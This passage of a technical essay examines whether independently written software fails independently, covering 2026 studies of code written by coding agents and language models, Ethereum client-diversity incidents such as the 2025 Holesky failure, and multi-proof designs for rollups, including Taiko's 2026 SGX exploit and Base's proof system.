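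The six UCLA programs compared intermediate results at fixed points, so that a program that had gone wrong could copy its state from the others. Knight and Leveson observed that this required every program to keep the same internal state, which left the programmers little room to vary their designs. Refereed delegation has the same requirement when the referee searches for a disputed step. If two servers use unrelated algorithms, their states won't match even when both are right, and the search will find nothing useful. Servers can differ freely only between points where the specification fixes the state, as separately written Ethereum clients do between blocks.

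Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and they left open whether N-version programming was worth using. Testing cannot settle this question for a customer who needs extreme reliability. A million inputs can show that three programs fail together about once per million, but confirming a rate of one in a billion would take billions. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such levels of reliability.

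### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because it meant paying to have the same program written several times. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and two studies from 2026 examined whether the bugs in these versions coincide.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding agents (systems that let a language model write, run and correct code): Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They requested 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs.

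More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The paper's totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on another ten. We can use this pattern to calculate the same averages as for the students' programs.

| Failures per million inputs | Students | Students, if independent | Agents | Agents, if independent |
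|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 | 387 | 387 |
| Two both fail | 13 | 0.36 | 57 | 0.10 |
| Three all fail | 1.1 | 0.0002 | 20 | 0.00002 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but three of them chosen at random all failed together about 18 times as often. A customer would therefore pick the agents to minimize the error rate of a single program, but the students to minimize the risk that all three servers are wrong. The comparison of single programs may also overstate the agents' advantage, since Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson did.

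Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. One error-prone part of one specification therefore accounts for most of the overlap, and another specification could give very different figures.

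Ron and colleagues nonetheless recommend the technique. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, down from 387 for one program, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. However, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ever failed, so on this task a customer would have done better to choose Codex than to combine several agents.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, using 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models each wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompts, about 200,000 programs in all. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests. For each pair of the remaining programs that had any failures, they compared the number of tests both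 failed with the number expected if each program's failures had been spread across the tests at random.

On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure rose to 72% for edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Some of this overlap is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, because the comparison treats all tests of the same type as equally hard. Programmers with nothing in common would also fail together on the hardest tests, so the excess does not prove that the models had learned to make the same mistakes.

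Differences between models are better evidence of a shared cause, because all the models faced the same tests. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, especially on edge cases. A vote among three programs achieved 27% of the improvement that independence would have allowed when all three came from one model, and 44% when they came from at least two. With five programs, the same-model figure fell to 24% and the mixed figure stayed at 44%.

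The most reliable pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by vote, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Nogueira and colleagues did not report how often every program in a group failed, which is the figure that matters for refereed delegation.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignoring how its contents were arranged. On another, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four of the twelve models had written 209 of them, and the strongest models had written none.

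The study left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in ordinary work. It also did not include the largest models then available. Its most useful finding for anyone planning to run several copies of one model is that two programs written under different prompts failed together almost exactly as often as two written under the same prompt. One prompt simply asked for a program, another asked the model to reason step by step first, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.

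## Shared bugs and client diversity on Ethereum

The Ethereum blockchain uses N-version programming on a large scale. Its software exists in separately written versions, called clients, and the computers that run them settle disagreements by a vote. When something goes wrong, several teams publish reports that explain how clients from different teams failed together.

### Validators, clients and finality

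A validator is a participant that has deposited ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and votes on new blocks of transactions in return for rewards. The deposit, or stake, determines the weight of the vote and is typically 32 ETH. One company may run thousands of validators. In each 12-second slot, one validator may propose a block. Every validator casts one vote, called an attestation, per epoch, which is 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes.

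Validators vote on checkpoints, which mark the boundaries between epochs. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it. If the next checkpoint also becomes justified, the earlier one becomes final, and validators can't reverse it without forfeiting a large part of all staked ether.

Each validator relies on two clients. An execution client (such as Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon or Reth) runs the transactions in a block and checks the results. A consensus client (such as Lighthouse, Prysm, Teku, Nimbus, Lodestar or Grandine) handles the votes and decides which chain of blocks to follow. A bug in either client can make a validator dishonest in the same sense that a server can be dishonest.

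### Why one third and two thirds matter

eth2book.info's *Diversity* works out the consequences of a bug from the client's share of the stake. It makes a great difference whether the client crashes or keeps running and accepts an invalid block.

| Stake on the faulty client | The client crashes | The client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The chain keeps finalising | The correct chain keeps finalising |
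| One third to two thirds | Finality stops | The chain splits, and neither side can finalise at first |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid chain becomes final, possibly within 13 minutes |

If a chain goes more than four epochs without finality, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak removes stake from validators that aren't voting on it, at a rate that grows with time. If half the stake is missing, the leak has to remove half of the missing stake before the remaining voters hold the two thirds needed for finality (50 out of 75), which takes three to four weeks. If the missing half is voting on a rival chain, the leak there drains the validators voting on the first chain. Each chain can then eventually finalise its own history, after which it would be practically impossible to reunite them.

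A crash causes delays and loses money, but it leaves no false record. A finalised error is much harder to undo, because validators can't simply switch to the correct chain. The rules forbid a validator to vote for two different checkpoints in the same epoch, or to cast a vote whose span of epochs surrounds that of an earlier vote. A validator that breaks either rule is slashed, which means it loses part of its stake and is expelled. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, shows that switching can be risky even before the wrong chain is final. Once a validator has voted to finalise a checkpoint on that chain, it risks slashing if it helps to finalise the correct chain before the correct chain has caught up.

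### May 2023: two clients with the same costly design

On May 11 and 12, 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising, first for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, the trigger was a flood of valid votes that referred to old blocks. Some consensus clients, including Lighthouse, produce such votes when their execution client stops responding. To check one, Prysm had to reconstruct the state of the chain at the old block. Its cache of recent reconstructions filled up, so it rebuilt the same states repeatedly until it had no capacity left for its ordinary duties.

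Prysm's developers put its share at 33% of the network, while Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* gives 37.6% of nodes, the computers that run the clients. Even on the higher figure, a failure of Prysm alone would have left about 62% of validators voting, but participation fell to 30.7%. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, traces the disruption to how clients such as Prysm and Teku processed old votes. Different teams wrote these two clients, Prysm in Go and Teku in Java.

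Lighthouse dropped the old votes and stayed online. Prysm's developers had deliberately kept them so that their client could follow many rival chains if the network split. They concede that Lighthouse's method worked better that day, but only because the network had not split. They argue that in a real split, Lighthouse would have made matters worse by not passing those votes on.

Limiting each client to a third of the network protects finality only against bugs that affect one client at a time. If Prysm had held 30% and Teku 20%, the design they shared could still have taken half the votes offline. Blockworks' *Ethereum Finality Hiccup a ‘Fire Drill’ That ‘Could Have Been Avoided’* reported that some people in the industry claimed finality would have survived under such a limit, but that doesn't follow.

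The damage was small, and the chain recovered without intervention. Prysm's developers estimate that validators lost 28 ETH in penalties and at least 55 ETH in missed revenue.

### February 2025: three clients with a wrong setting

Developers used the Holesky test network to try out upgrades before applying them to the main network, or mainnet. On February 24, 2025, they activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky. One of its changes, EIP-6110, required execution clients to read new validators' deposits from a contract (a program stored on the blockchain) that has a different address on each network. According to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, EIP-6110 specified only the mainnet address.

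Three of the five execution client teams, those of Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had not set the right deposit contract address for Holesky. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, Geth's developers say that their client had no address set at all. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some clients defaulted to an address made up entirely of zeros, while others used the mainnet address. Either value would make a client look for deposits in the wrong place. All three clients therefore accepted an invalid block, even though they did not all use the same wrong address. Erigon and Reth rejected the block.

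ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that validators with 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid chain within 50 minutes of the upgrade. The figure reached 71%, which justified the checkpoint and left the chain one step from finality. Michael Sproul, a Lighthouse developer, had already shut down his team's validators to prevent finality, and ChainSafe, which develops Lodestar, then shut down its own. By luck, an unrelated Lodestar bug had kept another 5% to 6% of the stake offline.

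ChainSafe's validators ran Lodestar, one of the least common consensus clients, but all of them used Geth as their execution client, so they voted for the invalid block along with other validators. By the time ChainSafe understood the problem, its validators were trapped on the invalid chain.

Recovery was slow because consensus clients are required to ignore any block that doesn't descend from the latest justified checkpoint, and that checkpoint was on the wrong chain (Seri-Levi, *The Pectra Holesky Incident*). The Lighthouse team had to add an option that let operators manually reject a specific block. At one point the correct chain was producing only 12% to 25% of the expected blocks, according to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. The chain regained finality on March 10, two weeks after the upgrade. So many validators had left by then that the exit queue was a year long, and developers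 launched a new test network, Hoodi, to take over some of Holesky's testing (Ethereum Foundation, 2025).

On March 5, the same upgrade caused trouble on Sepolia, another test network. Sepolia's deposit contract also recorded a token transfer with each deposit. Van der Wijden (2025) explains in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* that Geth required every record from the contract to be 576 bytes long and reported an error for one of 32 bytes. Beiko (2025) reports in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* that many execution clients could not include transactions in blocks. Validators restored normal service the same day. The clients had relied on the same assumption about the contract, which was true on mainnet but not on Sepolia.

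### December 2025: one client fails and finality survives

On December 4, 2025, the day after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all Prysm nodes ran out of resources. The cause was much the same as in 2023. Prysm received votes from nodes that had fallen behind and rebuilt old states to check them, sometimes attempting more than 700 such checks at once. Its developers had introduced the bug in a change that had run on test networks for a month without triggering it.

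Participation fell to 75%, about eight points above the level at which finality would have stopped. Over 42 epochs, validators failed to produce 248 of 1,344 blocks and missed about 382 ETH in rewards. Data Always, a researcher at the blockchain company Flashbots, notes that the share of missed slots peaked above 30% but the chain never stopped finalising, and calls the incident one of the largest such disruptions since Ethereum adopted staking (*How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, 2025). Operators fixed the problem by restarting Prysm with an option the installed version already had.

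Other clients handled the old votes this time, and fewer validators depended on Prysm than in 2023. If Prysm had still run 37.6% of the network, its failure alone would have stopped finality.

### Client shares

*Data Methodology*, which explains the published estimates of these shares, says there is no sure way to tell which client a validator runs. One common method is to crawl the network and query each node for its client, but this counts a node with one validator the same as a node with a thousand. The thresholds depend on stake, so a count of nodes can overstate or understate a client's share.

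The most recent figures in the table are from Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, which counted 5,661 execution nodes and 7,719 consensus nodes as of June 9, 2026. The earlier figures are from *Client diversity* (2025), a page on Ethereum's official website. The differences between the columns may reflect different methods as well as real change.

| Layer | Client | October 2025, *Client diversity* | June 2026, Ethernodes |
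|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Lighthouse | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Consensus | Prysm | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Consensus | Teku | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Consensus | Nimbus | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Consensus | Lodestar | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Execution | Geth | 41% | 39.5% |
| Execution | Nethermind | 38% | 27.2% |
| Execution | Besu | 16% | 11.5% |
| Execution | Reth | 2% | 14.6% |
| Execution | Erigon | 3% | 4.7% |

A different method uses relays, services that pass finished blocks to validators and can see which consensus client sent each request. Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, found that validators using only Lighthouse accounted for 39% of slots in the second week of December 2025, up from 26% in January. The figure is 45% excluding slots in which the validator never contacted the relay. Counting everyone who might be using Lighthouse alongside other clients raises it to 69%,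 an upper limit. Data Always saw no meaningful increase in Lighthouse's share in the days after Prysm's outage, although Prysm's developers feared that the outage had driven operators to Lighthouse.

All of these estimates put Lighthouse above one third, so a crash in Lighthouse alone would probably stop finality. Only the upper limit puts it above two thirds. On the execution layer, no single client comes near two thirds, but the three that failed together on Holesky made up 78% of the nodes in June 2026. If their share of the stake is similar, a shared error like that on mainnet could lead them to finalise an invalid chain.

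### The costs of running different clients

More clients mean more code and more bugs. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists bugs in all eleven clients it covers. Geth had an error in modular exponentiation, Erigon computed the wrong state hash for a valid block, and Prysm's check of a cryptographic proof disagreed with other clients' checks. On a network with only one client, such a bug could not split the chain, because every node would make the same mistake.

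Developers also find many of these bugs through disagreements between clients. In February 2025, a participant in an audit competition reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a cryptographic operation. Nethermind passed all three test cases and Geth, the more popular client, passed only one, according to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025). Sigma Prime, the company that develops Lighthouse, looks for such differences by feeding the same generated inputs to several clients. Like refereed delegation, this method misses any error that all the clients share.

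For an operator, an unpopular client brings extra work and some risk. In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind took the validators running it offline for four hours, and their operators lost income while the rest of the network kept running. Coinbase, one of the largest operators, had used only Geth since 2020 because it said no other execution client met its technical requirements. FXStreet (2024) reported that Coinbase planned to add others. Running several clients also takes more work. After Holesky, the Besu team complained that maintaining five configurations took too much time during an emergency, and decided to use two consensus clients on its test networks. ChainSafe drew the opposite lesson and planned to spread its validators evenly across all five execution clients.

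Ethereum's penalties are meant to push operators away from the most popular client. Slashing costs each offender more when many offend together, and the inactivity leak is most likely to start when a widely used client fails. A rational operator might still choose the most popular client, because running another one is certain to take extra work, while a catastrophic bug in the popular one may never appear. If such a bug did appear and the faulty chain became final, the community might even rewrite the specification and the other clients to match it, and operators who had run a correct client would then pay the penalties. eth2book.info describes such a rewrite as unfair and often infeasible.

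Some operators run several clients despite the extra work. In February 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Treasury Staking Initiative* (2026) announced that the foundation was staking about 70,000 ETH using minority clients and Vouch, a program that connects a validator to several clients at once. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes an operator, RockLogic, that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients. LambdaClass develops one of these clients, so it has an interest in the practice.

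Consulting several clients before each vote helps only if enough of them are right. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes that operators running different clients share one validator and abstain when too few of them agree on the checkpoints. In its example, three of four operators must agree. But if a group had run Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth on Holesky, three of its operators would have been on the invalid chain, which is enough for the group to vote for that chain.

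### Why one correct client loses a vote

Erigon and Reth correctly rejected the invalid Holesky block, but the validators running them held too little stake to finalize the correct chain.

If a customer had hired five servers to process the same blocks, each running a different execution client, three would have reported that the disputed block was valid, while Erigon and Reth would have reported that it was invalid. The clients' internal states match only between blocks, so the referee would have searched for the first block on which the servers disagreed and executed that block itself. It would have ruled for Erigon and Reth, and would have reached the same result if Reth had been the only correct server. Similarly, during the crashes of May 2023, a single Lighthouse server that answered on time would have given the customer a result.

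However, the referee would have needed the right deposit address. A referee configured with Geth's settings would have ruled against the two correct servers, and one built from the text of EIP-6110 alone would have had only the mainnet address. On Holesky, developers did the referee's job by working out which address was right, agreeing on which chain was valid, and telling operators which block to reject.

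Ethereum can't simply replace its vote with a referee, because it has no outside party that everyone trusts. Validators also have to choose between competing blocks that are both valid, and recomputation can't settle that choice.

A vote can penalise a server that fixes a bug before the others do. During the Sepolia failure, ChainSafe installed Geth's fix on one of its nodes an hour or two before the time operators had agreed on. The node missed blocks until ChainSafe put the faulty version back.

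Referees that run as programs on Ethereum also depend on the validators' vote, because validators' clients execute them. If validators with more than two thirds of the stake used clients that made the same error in executing a referee, the chain could finalise a ruling against an honest server.

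## Several proof systems for one rollup

A rollup is a blockchain that executes its transactions outside Ethereum and posts the transaction data to Ethereum. It also posts a hash of the resulting state, called a state root. Users move money in and out through a bridge, a contract on Ethereum that pays withdrawals according to the latest root it has accepted. Anyone who gets a false root accepted can withdraw other people's money.

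Rollups use three main kinds of proof to show the bridge that a root is correct. An optimistic proof is refereed delegation with a contract as referee. The bridge accepts a root after a waiting period, typically seven days, unless someone challenges it and wins the dispute. A zero-knowledge (ZK) proof is a short mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, which a contract can check without rerunning the program. A trusted-hardware proof is a signature from a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that is supposed to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program or reading its keys.

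An optimistic rollup needs only one honest challenger, but if all the challengers run the same program, a bug in it still gets through. If the bug credits an account with 1,000 ETH instead of 100, nobody disputes the false root, and seven days later the bridge pays out the extra 900 ETH. An attacker who finds the bug first can trigger it on purpose. A ZK or TEE proof of the same program would not help, because the program ran as written.

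The proof system itself can have bugs. According to the slides *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*, one group's ZK circuits for Ethereum's rules came to 34,469 lines of code, and that much code will not be free of bugs for a long time. One remedy is a multi-proof system, which accepts a root only when a set number of different proof systems approve it.

### How many approvals to require

A proof system is unsound if someone can use it to prove a false root, and incomplete if there is a true root that nobody can prove with it. If the bridge requires every system to approve a root, one sound system is enough to keep a false root out, but one incomplete system can halt the rollup. If any single approval is enough, the rollup keeps going as long as one system works, but one unsound system can let a false root in. A 2-of-3 rule prevents a single unsound system from letting in a false root and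 a single incomplete system from halting the rollup.

Suppose that each year, each of three systems has a 1% chance of approving a false root and a separate 1% chance of stopping. If failures are independent and $p$ is the chance that one system fails, at least two of the three fail with probability $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$. The last two columns of the table instead use the beta-factor model and assume that one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects all three systems.

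| Approvals required | False root accepted (independent) | Rollup halts (independent) | False root accepted (common cause) | Rollup halts (common cause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.10% | 2.77% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any one | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 2.77% | 0.10% |

If the three systems' errors are independent, requiring all three approvals makes a false root about 300 times less likely than requiring two. With the common cause, it makes a false root only about a fifth less likely, and the rollup still halts 22 times as often. The stricter rule helps more when the common cause affects only two of the systems, lowering the chance of a false root from 0.13% to about 0.001%.

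These figures do not account for an attacker. Two servers with different bugs usually disagree, but a soundness bug can let an attacker choose which false statement to prove. An attacker who knows of one such bug in each of two proof systems can therefore get both to approve the same false root, even if the bugs are unrelated.

*Working Group to Accelerate L2 Multiproving*, a proposal to make multi-proof systems standard, calls it "astronomically unlikely" that provers from different teams and codebases would share a critical soundness bug. However, in Knight and Leveson's experiment, students worked separately and many of their programs still failed on the same inputs. Even if the claim is right, it covers only shared bugs, and an attacker can do just as much damage with two unrelated bugs, one in each prover.

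### Buterin's 2-of-3 proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025) that it was very plausible that a bug in shared code would affect several ZK systems, or that an attacker would find a bug in one system and keep it secret until they found one in another. He therefore proposed combining one ZK system, one TEE system and one optimistic system.

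| Systems that approve the root | When the root becomes final |
|---|---|
| ZK and TEE | Immediately |
| ZK or TEE, but not both | After seven days, if the optimistic dispute game also clearly favours it |
| Optimistic only | Not final |

The design can also include a security council, a group of people who can jointly change the rollup's contracts. The council could replace the TEE prover's code immediately, but would have to wait 30 days to replace the ZK or optimistic code. Buterin suggests that it might also be allowed to act immediately when a proof system provably contradicts itself.

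He argues that this is the only 2-of-3 combination that meets his goals. Let $zk$, $tee$, $op$ and $sc$ be how many of the three places go to ZK systems, TEE systems, optimistic systems and the security council. Optimistic proofs and councils are too slow for immediate finality, so $zk + tee \ge 2$. TEEs and councils both require some trust in people or manufacturers, and should not be able to finalise a root without a fully trustless system, so $tee + sc < 2$. The rollup should also not rely on two ZK systems, so $zk < 2$. The only solution is one ZK, one TEE and one optimistic system.

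In the normal case, however, the optimistic system gives no protection against a false root that the ZK and TEE systems both approve, because the root is final before anyone can dispute it. The fast route is a 2-of-2 rule in which both systems must approve the root, so its safety depends on at least one of them being sound.

Buterin would allow the optimistic system to use a second ZK system, so that a challenger could settle a dispute in one round by proving the root wrong. A false root would then be accepted only if the first ZK system was unsound and the second was incomplete. He considers this much less likely than both systems being unsound.

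A ZK system's completeness can also help expose its unsoundness. In *Protecting ZK-based Rollups against Invalid Proposals that Pass Verification*, Ranellucci and Bai propose letting anyone answer a false root by proving the correct one for the same block. Two valid proofs of different roots show that the system is broken, so the contract disables it, discards every root that isn't yet final and switches to a backup. In Buterin's design, the rollup would continue with the TEE and optimistic systems, and both would have to approve.

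This safeguard needs a waiting period long enough for somebody to produce the second proof, which rules out immediate finality. It also fails if the bug is in the program that the proof is about, because anyone who runs that program gets the same false root as the attacker and has nothing to contradict it with.

### When a council should overrule the proofs

A security council can rescue a rollup from a faulty proof system, but its members can make mistakes, lose their keys or steal. Buterin (2025) models this trade-off in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, using three stages of rollup security. At stage 0, the council can overrule the proof system by simple majority. At stage 1, overruling it takes at least 75% of the council, and the council must include enough members from outside the organisation that runs the rollup to block a decision. At stage 2, the council can act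 only on a provable bug, such as a disagreement between two proof systems, and can choose only between the answers they gave.

In the model, each member has an independent 10% chance of "breaking". A broken member both signs wrong decisions and fails to sign right ones. There is a single proof system, which fails with probability $p$. The rollup's chance of failure depends on the stage:

- At stage 0, with four votes needed from a council of seven, the rollup fails if at least four members break, which happens 0.2728% of the time.
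- At stage 1, with six votes needed from a council of eight, it fails if the proof system fails and at least three members break, so that the rest cannot correct it. Three or more break 3.809% of the time. It also fails if six or more members break, which happens 0.00234% of the time. The total is about $0.03809p + 0.0000234$.
- At stage 2, the council plays no part because there is only one proof system, so the chance of failure is $p$.

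Setting these equal gives the points at which a rollup should move from one stage to the next. Stage 0 is best if the proof system fails more than about 7.1% of the time, stage 2 is best if it fails less than about 0.0024% of the time (once in 41,000), and stage 1 is best in between.

Buterin warns that council members are not really independent, because they could collude, or someone could coerce them all or hack them in the same way. He calls these "common mode failures". If one in ten of each member's failures comes from something that breaks the whole council, stage 1 fails at least 1% of the time. Stage 2 then becomes the better choice once the proof system's failure rate is below about 1%, rather than 0.0024%.

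His other caveat is that a rollup could combine several independent proof systems. This could make $p$ very low, and at stage 2 the council would break ties between the systems. He concludes that both caveats favour stages 1 and 2 over stage 0. But the second caveat depends on the proof systems being independent, and a common cause of failure would raise $p$ again.

Buterin recommends that new rollups start at stage 1 or higher. Critics of stage 1 say that six of eight members may not sign quickly enough in an emergency, and in response he suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two. He also thinks rushing to stage 2 is a mistake, especially if it takes time away from making the proof system more secure.

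### What different proof systems share

Taiko, a rollup that adopted multi-proofs early, has four proof systems. Two run in SGX, Intel's version of a TEE, one with Geth's code and the other with Reth's. The other two use SP1 and RISC Zero, ZK virtual machines (zkVMs) that can prove the execution of any program compiled for RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. When Taiko set out its approach, it expected that if one proof broke, the others would be unlikely to have exactly the same vulnerability.

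However, the systems share a good deal, starting with the state-transition program, which applies the rollup's rules to each block. Taiko builds its SP1, RISC Zero and SGX provers with one codebase, Raiko. According to Taiko's *Update on Multi-Proofs*, the SP1 prover executes a block builder based on Reth. If the RISC Zero prover runs the same builder, a bug in it could make both zkVMs produce valid proofs of the same false root.

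Developers typically write programs for zkVMs in Rust, and a compiler translates them into RISC-V instructions. A zkVM proves what those instructions did, so it cannot detect whether the compiler translated the source code correctly.

Proof systems may also depend on the same cryptography. SP1 uses an open-source library called Plonky3, and a flaw in a library can affect every system built on it. layerqu, a website that tracks the threat from quantum computers, reports that Taiko converts SP1 and RISC Zero proofs into a compact type of proof called Groth16, over the same elliptic curve, so that Ethereum can check them. Breaking that curve would therefore break both kinds of proof.

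Taiko's Inbox contract on Ethereum receives every type of proof and passes each to its own verifier, according to an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin. A bug in the Inbox could finalise a false root even if every verifier worked. Whoever holds the keys to upgrade these contracts can also replace all the proof systems at once.

A bug can also lie between two parts that each work as designed, and a sound zkVM does not prevent this kind of bug. Before the rollup Base introduced a multi-proof system in 2026, Immunefi ran an audit competition on the code. Participants reported that the program Base proved and the contract that checked the proof could use different block ranges for the same proof. Oxastronatey (2026), one of the participants, explained that a valid proof for a shorter stretch of blocks could pass as a proof for the full range.

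### Soundness bugs and differential fuzzing

Researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in zkVMs. In 2025, LambdaClass disclosed that a malicious prover could produce false proofs in version 3 of SP1. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1 did not verify a list of key proof components, did not always enforce a flag meant to confirm that a proof was complete, and relied on Plonky3, which did not fully check some calculations. Succinct, which develops SP1, fixed the problem before anyone lost money. In June 2025, Taiko's SP1 verifier also needed a patch for a critical vulnerability in Plonky3, according to L2BEAT, a website that tracks rollups.

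Other zkVMs have had similar problems. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a bug in RISC Zero that let a prover invent the values a program read from memory. Arguzz, a fuzzer that searches for bugs by running many generated tests, found it in 2025. In 2026, zkSecurity's AI auditor found a bug in OpenVM that let a prover forge the result of a cryptographic check. The developers of both zkVMs have released fixes.

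zkSecurity built zkvmBlast, a differential fuzzer, to find where zkVMs disagree. It ran the same RISC-V programs on SP1, RISC Zero, OpenVM, Pico and Airbender, and compared the results with those of Spike, a reference simulator. This comparison can reveal an error that all five zkVMs share, unless Spike has it too. In a separate test on three of the zkVMs, zkSecurity altered a value while the zkVM was generating a proof, then checked whether an unmodified verifier accepted the result.

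The campaigns found seven new bugs. In three cases, a zkVM could not prove a valid program. In the other four, it executed a program incorrectly, but the prover or verifier rejected the run. None of the seven would have let a false root through. The only soundness bug was the known one in RISC Zero, which zkSecurity reproduced as a check on its method.

Several zkVMs made the same mistakes. RISC-V has a register that always holds zero, and a processor discards anything a program writes to it. SP1 and Pico could not prove a program that wrote a nonzero value to that register. In the configuration zkSecurity tested, a jump to an address that isn't a multiple of four should stop the program with an error, but SP1, OpenVM and Pico kept running. Like the students' geometry mistakes, these errors occurred in rare cases that standard tests missed. They may be due to shared code, a difficult specification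 or both.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, did not catch all such bugs either. Succinct and Nethermind proved the soundness of the core instructions in a newer version of SP1, but not their completeness. That version could not prove certain valid jumps to odd-numbered addresses, and zkSecurity found the same kind of bug in Pico.

These results weaken the case for using a second ZK system in Buterin's optimistic dispute game. An attacker would need a soundness bug in the first system and a completeness bug in the second, and completeness bugs appear to be fairly common. zkSecurity points out that an attacker can also craft a transaction to trigger one. Two soundness bugs may still be harder to find, but the gap is probably smaller than a count of accidental failures alone would suggest.

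### Taiko's exploit and its new rule

Until 2026, Taiko required two of its four proofs for each block. One had to be the SGX proof that used Geth, but the other could be the SGX proof that used Reth, so a ZK proof was optional.

On June 22, 2026, an attacker stole about $1.7 million from Taiko's bridge. Early on, Taiko publicly attributed the theft to a flaw in how the bridge verified messages, according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traced the theft to two mistakes in the SGX system. Someone had put the private key for signing Taiko's enclaves (the sealed programs that SGX runs) in a public code repository. The contract for checking new enclaves also accepted ones running in a debugging mode that exposes their memory. Together, these mistakes let the attacker register a prover and sign false results.

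Taiko's rule required two proofs, so the attacker probably defeated both SGX systems in the same way. The differences between Geth and Reth offer no protection against someone who can sign any result. The rollup made no state updates for the next seven and a half days.

Since August 3, at least one of the two proofs has had to come from SP1 or RISC Zero, according to L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia*. An attacker who controls only the SGX systems can no longer finalise a false root. However, one proof from each zkVM is also enough, so the rollup can still rely on two ZK systems alone, which Buterin wanted to avoid.

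As of October 2026, only two approved provers may submit proofs to Taiko. This makes it harder for an outsider to exploit a soundness bug, but the rollup stops if both provers stop. Four of the five members of Taiko's security council can replace the contracts immediately, without the 30-day delay in Buterin's proposal.

### Base's two proof systems

Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, switched to a multi-proof system on May 26, 2026. According to Base, a program in an Amazon Web Services enclave normally re-executes each range of blocks and signs the resulting root. Anyone can submit an SP1 proof to support or dispute that root.

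According to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, a single proof of either kind makes a root final after five days if nobody successfully challenges it, and both together make it final after one day. An SP1 proof overrides a contradictory TEE proof. If two proofs of the same kind contradict each other, the contract permanently disables that kind, much as Ranellucci and Bai suggested. Base therefore accepts one approval if there are five days for objections, whereas Buterin's design always requires two.

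Base (2026) says an attacker would have to compromise "multiple independent systems" to exploit the one-day route. But the same upgrade ended support for all but one execution client and one consensus client. A challenger who recomputes a root with those clients will repeat any mistake they contain. If the enclave and the SP1 program use the same code, their proofs will contain the same mistake.

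The two systems also share their administration. Coinbase and Base's security council must both approve any upgrade to the main contracts, but approved upgrades take effect immediately. Coinbase alone controls the list of approved TEE provers. Until an upgrade in October 2026, the TEE system also used RISC Zero contracts to check its enclaves' credentials, so it relied partly on another company's ZK proofs.

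A soundness bug in SP1 could expose several rollups at once, because many now depend on it. L2BEAT lists Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph as users of the same SP1 verifier code as Base, and Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* reports that SP1 secures more than $10 billion in total. On Base, anyone who noticed a false root backed only by an SP1 proof would have five days to prove the correct root and disable the verifier.

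## Processors that compute wrongly without warning

A server that runs correct software will still return a wrong answer if its processor miscalculates. Most hardware faults crash the machine or raise an error signal. Some do neither, and engineers call the result silent data corruption. A server with such a processor counts as dishonest, although its operator may never notice the error.

### A power that came out as zero

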